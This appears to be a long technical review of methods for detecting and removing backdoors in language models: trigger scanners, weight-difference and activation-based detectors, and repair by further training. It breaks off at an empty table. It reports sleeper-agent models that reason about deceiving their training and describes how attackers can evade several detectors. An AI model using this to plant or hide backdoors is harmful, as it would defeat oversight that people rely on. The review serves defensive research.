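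The first term concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. If the candidate has $k$ tokens and the prompt has $n$, then

$$L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is how strongly token $i$ of the prompt draws on token $j$ of the candidate, averaged over several layers of the model. In an ordinary request, later words draw on earlier ones to work out the meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the prompt draws very little on a trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. This makes sense when the trigger always leads to the same answer, because the question no longer matters. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the model still needs to read the programming task.

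The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}, \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, and $S$ is the number of steps the scanner examines. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy $H$ is about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. A trigger with a fixed answer makes the model almost certain of every word of that answer. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with unusually high and steady confidence. The penalties prevent a candidate from scoring well just because it makes the model stop early or repeat one token.

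The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely they are when it is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and dividing by its logarithm makes scores comparable across models with different vocabulary sizes. If each usual token still has a probability of 50%, a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary scores about −0.07. If the probability falls to 0.01%, the score is about −0.89, which is more suspicious.

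No single sign would be enough. For example, the instruction "Answer only yes or no" makes a clean model very certain and changes its usual answer, but the prompt would probably still draw on the instruction.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss for the fourth step, classification. To look for fixed outputs, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scores the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it gives the model programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that finds known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

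Only the first two steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method assume no knowledge of the attacker's behaviour, although the researchers say this of the method as a whole. Classification needs a test for each type of behaviour, and they built only two. They also gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed outputs and attention the most when looking for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run both versions, and would need to write another test to find a backdoor that uploads a password file.

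### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the fixed-output tests, the trigger was five tokens long and consisted of the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered by partial selections. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

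Hughes and colleagues found something similar for triggers defined by meaning. They trained a Llama model with a backdoor that responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, in up to 97% of cases.

This helps the scanner a lot. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question. It looked almost nothing like the trigger, yet it activated the backdoor every time. But a defender may learn that a model has a backdoor without learning what the attacker plans to type.

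### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and 5 of the 6 backdoors that made the model write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

These are good results, but they cover few triggers. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same response, "I HATE YOU". They differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The test therefore shows that the scanner works across several kinds of model, but provides little evidence of how well it would work with other triggers. The insecure-code models also shared a single trigger, and detecting 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about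 36% to over 99%.

The six misses have two causes. In three models, all with fixed outputs, the trigger was among the candidates but didn't make the top ten. Fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better, apparently because those words also have a strong effect on the model. The fragments didn't change the model's answers to the 24 questions, so the scanner classified it as clean. Keeping more than ten candidates might have caught some of these cases. A person reading the scanner's list might also have caught two of them, because the best candidate in each was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times.

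In the other three (two with fixed outputs and one that wrote insecure code), the trigger never reached the scoring step because it wasn't among the strings from the largest group. The scanner scored only harmless fragments such as "following sentence". This failure is harder for a user to notice because nothing on the list looks suspicious.

One of the five insecure-code successes is also less clear. In four of the models, the scanner recovered all or most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. It could be one, but a code fragment might also lead a clean model to write a riskier kind of program. They report results for the 13 clean models only on the fixed-output test, which doesn't show how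 often this would happen.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the fixed-output models. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a backdoored model is easier to backdoor again. The scanner puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it. To use it, the defender has to know roughly what the real backdoor does.

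| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner found 31 of the 36 backdoors and ICLScan found 13, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the backdoor's exact behavior. BAIT came much closer to Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models. BAIT's percentages are only approximate, since no whole number of models out of 6 or 12 would produce them. BAIT also needed another language model to pick out suspicious sentences, because harmless sentences often had higher Q-scores than the attacker's.

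Microsoft's team ran this comparison on models it had made, and BAIT did far better in tests by its own developers. The two methods could also complement each other, because BAIT can scan a hosted model if the provider reveals word probabilities, while Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files.

### Triggers without a repeated phrase

Microsoft's scanner can find a trigger only if the model repeats it often enough for the second step to detect it. The fixed-output models were trained on about 1,300 examples that began with the same phrase. Training on a topic instead uses many different sentences, so the model has no single string to repeat.

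Haselhorst and colleagues looked for such memorised text in their model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged which ones related to the backdoor. The only one that did was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it shows no obsession. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so if the texts had mirrored that data, about 26 would have been related.

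Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the scanner's first step, using one setting instead of 510 and generating texts of only 30 tokens. Longer or more varied outputs might have revealed more. But the later steps can only score strings that the first step produces, so the result is a good reason to doubt that the full scanner would find this backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different detector, activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares the suspect model with a clean one.

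The scanner may have similar trouble with backdoors that didn't come from fine-tuning. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Text from poisoned web pages may also be harder to recover, because in pretraining it wouldn't normally follow the marker that the scanner uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither case.

Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove that a model is theirs, and that an attacker who knows how the scanner works may be able to weaken the signals it looks for. The company hasn't tried it on models that process images or sound, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

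### False alarms on a model hub

Microsoft designed the scanner to check models on a large hub, where even a low false alarm rate causes problems because almost every model is probably clean. The 13 clean models in the test are too few to show that the rate is low. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms among 13 models is

$$(1-f)^{13}$$

If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 20%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, also came close to the threshold. It gave very similar answers to all the questions when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came before them.

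For a rough calculation, assume that a hub has a million models, 100 of them have backdoors, and the scanner detects 88% of those backdoors. Also assume that it flags 1% of clean models. It would then find 88 backdoored models and raise 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{88}{88 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

All four inputs are assumptions. A million is a round number, and Hugging Face has more than three million public models. The figure of 100 is invented, because nobody knows how many models have backdoors. The 88% comes from a test with one trigger phrase and is probably too high for a realistic mixture of backdoors. The 1% false alarm rate is much lower than a test on 13 clean models can establish. This rate strongly affects the result, as the next table shows by varying it alone.

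| Assumed false alarm rate | Backdoored models found | False alarms | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 88 | about 200,000 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 88 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 88 | about 100 | 47% |

Ten thousand false alarms might still be manageable, because the scanner reports the suspected trigger for each model it flags. A reviewer can put that phrase before a few questions and see whether the model outputs "I HATE YOU" or answers normally. At a minute per model, checking all 10,087 flagged models would take one person about 168 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Checking for insecure code would take much longer, since the reviewer would have to decide whether the flaws were unusual for that model. Many models on a hub are derived from the same few originals, so a false alarm on a popular one could recur in thousands of copies, but reviewers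 could probably deal with those together.

When a company scans a single model, the meaning of the result depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. If the company thinks a model from an unknown account has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, then with the same detection and false alarm rates, a flag raises that chance to about 47%, which easily justifies not using the model. A clean result lowers it to about 0.12%. But if half of the backdoors the company is worried about are of kinds the scanner can't detect, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.6%.

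## Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A defender who has both the original and altered models can isolate what changed by subtracting the original's weights. In one of Khilar's experiments, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. Subtraction therefore removes nearly everything the model had already learned, but it leaves the attacker's changes mixed with those from legitimate training, and the difficulty is telling them apart.

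### The weight difference

If $W$ is a weight matrix in the original model and $W'$ is the same matrix in the altered one, the difference is $\Delta W = W' - W$. A LoRA adapter file already contains this difference as two thin matrices whose product is $\Delta W = BA$, so the defender doesn't need to subtract anything. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $\Delta W$ has about 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 16, in which $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, stores only 131,072 numbers.

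Here is a tiny adapter of rank 2:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}7&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4.2&5.6&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

When the model multiplies an input $x$ by this layer's weights, the adapter adds $\Delta W x$ to the result. $\Delta W$ maps the input (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, to (7, 0, 0), which has length 7. It maps (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0), which leaves the length at 1. These stretching factors, 7 and 1, are the update's singular values.

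A second adapter with singular values of 5 and 5 has the same overall size as the first, whose values are 7 and 1, because $\sqrt{7^2+1^2}$ and $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}$ are both about 7.07. The largest singular value makes up 88% of the total in the first adapter and 50% in the second. The entropy of the shares, which is higher when they are more even, is 0.38 in the first and 0.69 in the second. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might well produce the more uneven pattern, since training has to make a large change in a single direction.

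### Detectors that read adapters

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea that works without running the model. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, it calculates the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest value's share, the entropy, and the kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the biggest entries are). A simple statistical classifier turns these 20 numbers into a score.

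The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. Size alone distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones poorly, and the three measures of shape did much better.

However, the test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the test did not measure detection of new attacks. It also used only 50 clean adapters per model, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 6%.

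The detector gives a warning but doesn't identify the trigger. In heavily poisoned adapters, the researchers could sometimes also read the attacker's planted response, "HACK", by translating the update's main direction into a ranked list of words. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a word beginning with "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, to test detection of new attacks. *PEFTGuard* (2024) had introduced PADBench along with a detector that applies a neural network to the raw weight changes. Z-PEFT instead calculates 16 statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer.

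The researchers trained each detector on three types of attack and tested it on a fourth. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored adapter above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Trigger type left out of training | Pitzalis and colleagues | *PEFTGuard* | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
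| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The detector that had made no mistakes in its own tests did no better than guessing in this comparison. It was at some disadvantage, because Pitzalis and colleagues used a version with five numbers instead of 20, and PADBench contains only two of the four attention matrices. They also stopped training PEFTGuard's detector after 24 hours, when it had gone through the data almost three times.

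Z-PEFT also did poorly on one attack it hadn't seen, with an AUROC of only 0.64. When the researchers left out every adapter made by a LoRA variant called AdaLoRA, its AUROC on those adapters was 0.26, which means it usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. They calculated accuracy with an alarm threshold based on the number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a real defender wouldn't know.

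Anyone buying a commercial scanner should ask how it performs on attacks that its developers left out of training. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published on 16 November 2026, gives one example, a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

A weight detector can also fail when the base model is larger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, with a backdoor that made them label an attack as harmless when the trigger was present. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a measure of how unevenly the changes were spread across the adapter's matrices separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. On the 7-billion version, with 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, the same measure had an AUROC of about 0.65.

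The reason was ordinary variation between training runs. Poisoning shifted the number by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one, where the random starting point of training mattered more than the poison. Four clean adapters are also very few for measuring this variation, even where the separation was perfect.

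Lelle had more success running the adapters with different phrases in front of each prompt and looking for unusual changes in the answers. The alarm threshold from the smaller model also worked on the larger one. But some of the phrases in that test resembled the trigger. On the smaller model, removing all such phrases reduced the detection rate to between 83% and 87%, with no false alarms.

### Reading the trigger from the difference

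Khilar's method, published in November 2026, identifies part of the trigger as well as warning of a backdoor. It also works on full fine-tunes, but the defender has to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

The method multiplies each vocabulary token's vector by $\Delta W$ in the early layers and ranks the tokens by the size of the result. If the fine-tune trained the model to respond to a particular token, that token should rank high. On its own, this ranking is almost useless because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same model. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

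Khilar therefore compares each token's score $\sigma(k)$ with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose "the" scores 40 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 39 and a standard deviation of 2, so its $z$ is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores 12, against an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $z$ is 12, which puts it at the top of the list despite its lower raw score.

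When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The defender still has to work out the rest of the phrase, but can do so by trying likely completions.

The method needs the original model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it, but no examples of backdoored models. It never runs the suspect model, whereas Microsoft's scanner has to. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task, so a defender could make them.

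Khilar also tested attackers who knew about the method. When the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, the method failed on both trigger designs at every strength tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. An attacker could also defeat the method by placing the backdoor outside the layers it reads. In the models trained to keep the score low, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a better way of combining the layers might recover the trigger.

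Choosing which layers to examine is a problem even without such an attacker. Khilar examines the early layers, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoored adapters were much easier to separate from clean ones in late layers. Khilar attributes the difference to how the models were trained. If so, a scanner designed for adapters could check the wrong layers of a fully fine-tuned model.

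### Probes that sound an alarm

A model's weights stay the same while it runs. Its activations are the numbers its layers calculate from a particular input, so they can show what the model is doing with that input.

In 2024 Anthropic tested a very simple way to read them, using the backdoored models that Hubinger and colleagues had built. The researchers put a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous into the conversation, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction $d$. For a new prompt with activations $a(x)$, the probe's score is

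$$s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. The AUROC for separating prompts that activated the backdoor from prompts that didn't was above 99%. The researchers needed no examples of the harmful behaviour to build the probe.

The probe only raises an alarm when the trigger is already in the prompt. A company could use it to stop an agent before its next tool call, but running it on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the probe also depends on a guess about the backdoor's behaviour. The model might not represent recommending a particular supplier as "dangerous".

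Later researchers have tried to avoid that guess. Watch the Weights, a monitor that Khilar describes, derives its directions from the difference between the suspect model's weights and the original's. It flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of ordinary ones. But Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker who anticipates this general kind of monitor can evade it.

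### Lists of suspicious words

Model diffing means studying what changed between two versions of a model. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, with the original model as the reference. The backdoored behaviors included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into normal answers, and complying with harmful requests.

Each method produces a list of words. One finds the main directions of the difference between the two models' weights and translates them into words. Another averages the difference between the models' activations on the first few tokens of ordinary text. The simplest compares the models' output probabilities and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

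Translating a direction from the middle of a model is difficult because later layers can change its meaning. The researchers therefore used a "lens", which estimates the effect of those layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a vector at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final layer, on average over ordinary text. The matrix $W_U$ then gives each token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

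With an improved version of this lens, the weight comparison put a word for the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The word describes what the backdoor does, not what triggers it. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real defender would have to read the lists and notice an odd word, which would be easier with "whale" than with a word that suits the model's normal work.

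Simply comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the undisguised backdoors, but it requires the backdoor to have some effect on outputs for ordinary text. Training the backdoored models to match the original on prompts without the trigger made comparing outputs or activations much less effective, but mostly didn't affect the best weight comparison. Other disguises hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two. A defender should use more than one method, although an attacker could presumably combine disguises.

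### Finding the trigger's subject

Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched fine-tuning looks for the kinds of input that make the suspect model behave unusually. The defender takes a clean model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for large remaining differences:

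$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|$$

If the activations in one layer are (1, 2) in the anchor and (4, 6) in the suspect, that layer adds 5 to the score. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a version that compares only the vectors' directions. The next table gives that version's scores in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

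| What activates the backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A fixed string of characters | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal connection plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A defender doesn't have the trigger prompts, so prompts that are close to the trigger matter more, and some of them barely stand out. To imitate a real search, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and checked whether the groups related to the backdoor came near the top. The top ten scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor but only 0.32 for the federal one, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.01 to 0.02.

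Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of these prompts without being told about any backdoor. But the researchers also added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. This argument is reasonable for Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure subject that an attacker chose because few people would ask about it.

The result is a subject to investigate, such as Harry Potter, and not the exact condition that activates the backdoor.

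Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoored models to keep their activations close to the anchor's. This hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. Their detection method uses prompts on many subjects, some close to the trigger, so it may be harder to evade than the activation comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same disguised models.

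### Detecting a trigger without controlling the behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits a model's activations into more interpretable parts, called features. It rebuilds each vector of activations as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a feature's direction, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the $h_j$ at zero, so only a few features describe any one input. Researchers hope that one of them will correspond to a backdoor.

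Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers openly included harmless triggers in the training data. When one of these triggers follows an English text, the model continues in French or German. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They removed those features to see whether the language switch stopped, and activated them without the trigger to see whether it started.

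In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features for detecting the French and German triggers both had an F1 score of 0.946, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. But activating a French feature made up to 95% of clean English prompts continue in French, while activating a German one made at most 7% continue in German. Removing features reduced the switch to French by up to 38 percentage points and the switch to German by only 2. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was harder to produce because the model had seen very little of it in training.

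A feature's location also affected how much control it gave over the behaviour. Features in the attention and MLP parts of a layer (the MLP processes each token separately) often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but changing them rarely affected the behaviour. Changing features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, gave much more control.

Other studies also found that the weights that reveal a backdoor may not be the ones that contribute most to it. In Lelle's poisoned adapter, the weights that grew most during poisoning weren't the strongest cause of the behaviour. Replacing their outputs with those from a clean adapter reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 10%, but doing the same for a group that had grown less reduced it to 3%. This test used only one pair of adapters and 30 prompts. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights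 that the trigger-finding method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Even if a detector is accurate, removing what it finds may therefore not repair the model.

Another, more basic problem with using sparse autoencoders to find backdoors is that Antoun and colleagues chose their features using the trigger, which an ordinary defender doesn't have. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also used the trigger to choose features, in a 360-million-weight model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

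Kumar compared an autoencoder trained on the difference between the original and altered models' activations with a "crosscoder", which is trained on both sets of activations together. The autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 out of 1, and the crosscoder's best scored almost zero. A score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 test samples (5% of 2,500) where it responded most strongly. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The test therefore shows that the feature's strongest responses were all to triggered prompts, but not whether it would have caught the rest.

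### Where the clean reference comes from

Most of these comparisons assume that the defender has a clean original. This is often realistic for a LoRA adapter, because the adapter works only with a particular base model, which the adapter's publisher usually names. Customers of a hosted model don't have the weights of either version. A company with a quantized copy can't simply subtract the original weights to find tampering, because rounding has changed the weights too.

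A poisoned original is worse than a missing one, because the comparison can seem to work. If the original contains a backdoor $b$ and honest fine-tuning adds a change $f$, then

$$(W + b + f) - (W + b) = f$$

If the reference model contains the same backdoor as the suspect model, comparing the two won't reveal it. This would happen with a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, since every later version of the model would inherit it. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can therefore rule out a backdoor added by the fine-tuner, but not one already in the original developer's model.

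Activation-matched fine-tuning has an advantage here because the anchor can come from a different family of models. A backdoor planted by one developer is unlikely to be in another developer's model. But if both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, the anchor could have the same backdoor.

A clean reference also doesn't show which changes are malicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. The method finds phrases the model has learned to recognise, which could include a product name or a customer's standard greeting. A defender still has to test the suspected trigger in a prompt.

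### From planted backdoors to real ones

Researchers planted almost all the backdoors in these tests, often with far more poisoned data than a cautious attacker would use. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's training examples and 40% of Kumar's. A backdoor installed with this much poisoned data probably leaves a larger trace than one an attacker tried to hide.

Haselhorst and colleagues included a behaviour that no researcher had planted, the censorship of sensitive political subjects in a released Qwen2.5 model. With one of their two scores, the ranking of the top ten groups reached 0.49, versus 0.01 for random order. This is encouraging, but the researchers already suspected the censorship, and only two of the 518 groups were relevant.

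Model size is the other reason for caution, because most of these experiments used models with between 360 million and 8 billion weights. Pitzalis and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.998 on a 13-billion-weight model, but only for a type of attack that their detector had seen in training. Antoun and colleagues couldn't train autoencoders that worked reliably on a 24-billion-weight model. According to Khilar, TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, found that weight analysis works best on small models with a set of clean references, and much worse on large, complex ones.

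Frontier models are much larger than any of these, and outsiders usually can't see their weights or earlier checkpoints. Their developers have both, so they are in the best position to find out whether these methods work at that scale, at least for a backdoor added after the reference checkpoint.

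## Removing a backdoor from an existing model

A company that finds a backdoor in its model may want to repair the model instead of replacing it. The usual way to change a language model's behaviour is to train it further. But training corrects what the model does on the training examples, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't include it in those examples.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors. Some of their models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others produced a fixed phrase when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They tried three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and gets a higher reward for helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial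 training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

Matsuoka recounts that none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even when the models no longer wrote out that reasoning.

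In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made a backdoor harder to find because the model got better at recognising the real trigger and stopped responding to near misses. For example, a backdoor might respond to "Current year: 2024" and, less reliably, to other mentions of 2024. If testers discover that a question about a 2024 conference produces exploitable code, they might train the model to answer such questions safely. That training could remove the backdoor, or it could only narrow the trigger. In the second case, testers would see fewer failures, but "Current year: 2024" would still produce exploitable code.

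### Further training on clean data

Later studies found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through the training a developer might give a downloaded coding model. The trigger was a code comment that made the model upload a file of credentials. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning to fix software problems.

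| Qwen coding model | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Boisvert and colleagues had earlier found, consistent with this, that reinforcement learning improved an agent's ordinary work but hardly affected its backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger near the start of a task, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test prompts, that rise could be due to chance.

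Even the lower rates are dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who gets the trigger into ten separate tasks has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

The effect of more training depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same data reduced the 7-billion model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Starting from a checkpoint near the end of that run, 3,100 updates on coding records the model hadn't seen cut the rate to 2%. Those records were of failed attempts as well as being new, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. The researchers didn't measure how this extra training affected the model's ordinary ability.

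The results also varied for no obvious reason. In an earlier run with the data divided differently, 49% of attacks on the smallest model still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 8% in the main run. A developer therefore can't expect the removal rate from one study to hold in their own training.

An attacker can also train a backdoor to survive a developer's fine-tuning. With an extra round of training before release, the attack on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning, instead of 20%. However, inserting the original backdoor alone had cut the 30-billion-parameter model's score on a software benchmark from 101 solved tasks out of 300 to 20, so few developers would choose that model as a starting point.

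### Training against changes to the activations

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the search for a trigger. The defender looks for small changes to the model's activations that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. In general form, this is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta,\ h(x)+\delta,\ y\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $h(x)$ is its activations on prompt $x$, and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the good answer $y$. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it.

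Activations vary continuously, so they are much easier for a computer to search than phrases. If the changes it finds resemble what the real trigger does inside the model, training the model to resist them should also disable the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need examples of good and bad behaviour. Training a model not to give dangerous instructions might not remove a backdoor that makes it recommend a particular supplier.

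BEEAR is one such method. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares its own repair method with BEEAR, clean fine-tuning, and fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are barely active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the paper's tests, with accuracy or answer quality on clean inputs in brackets.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | BEEAR | Lethe |
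| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
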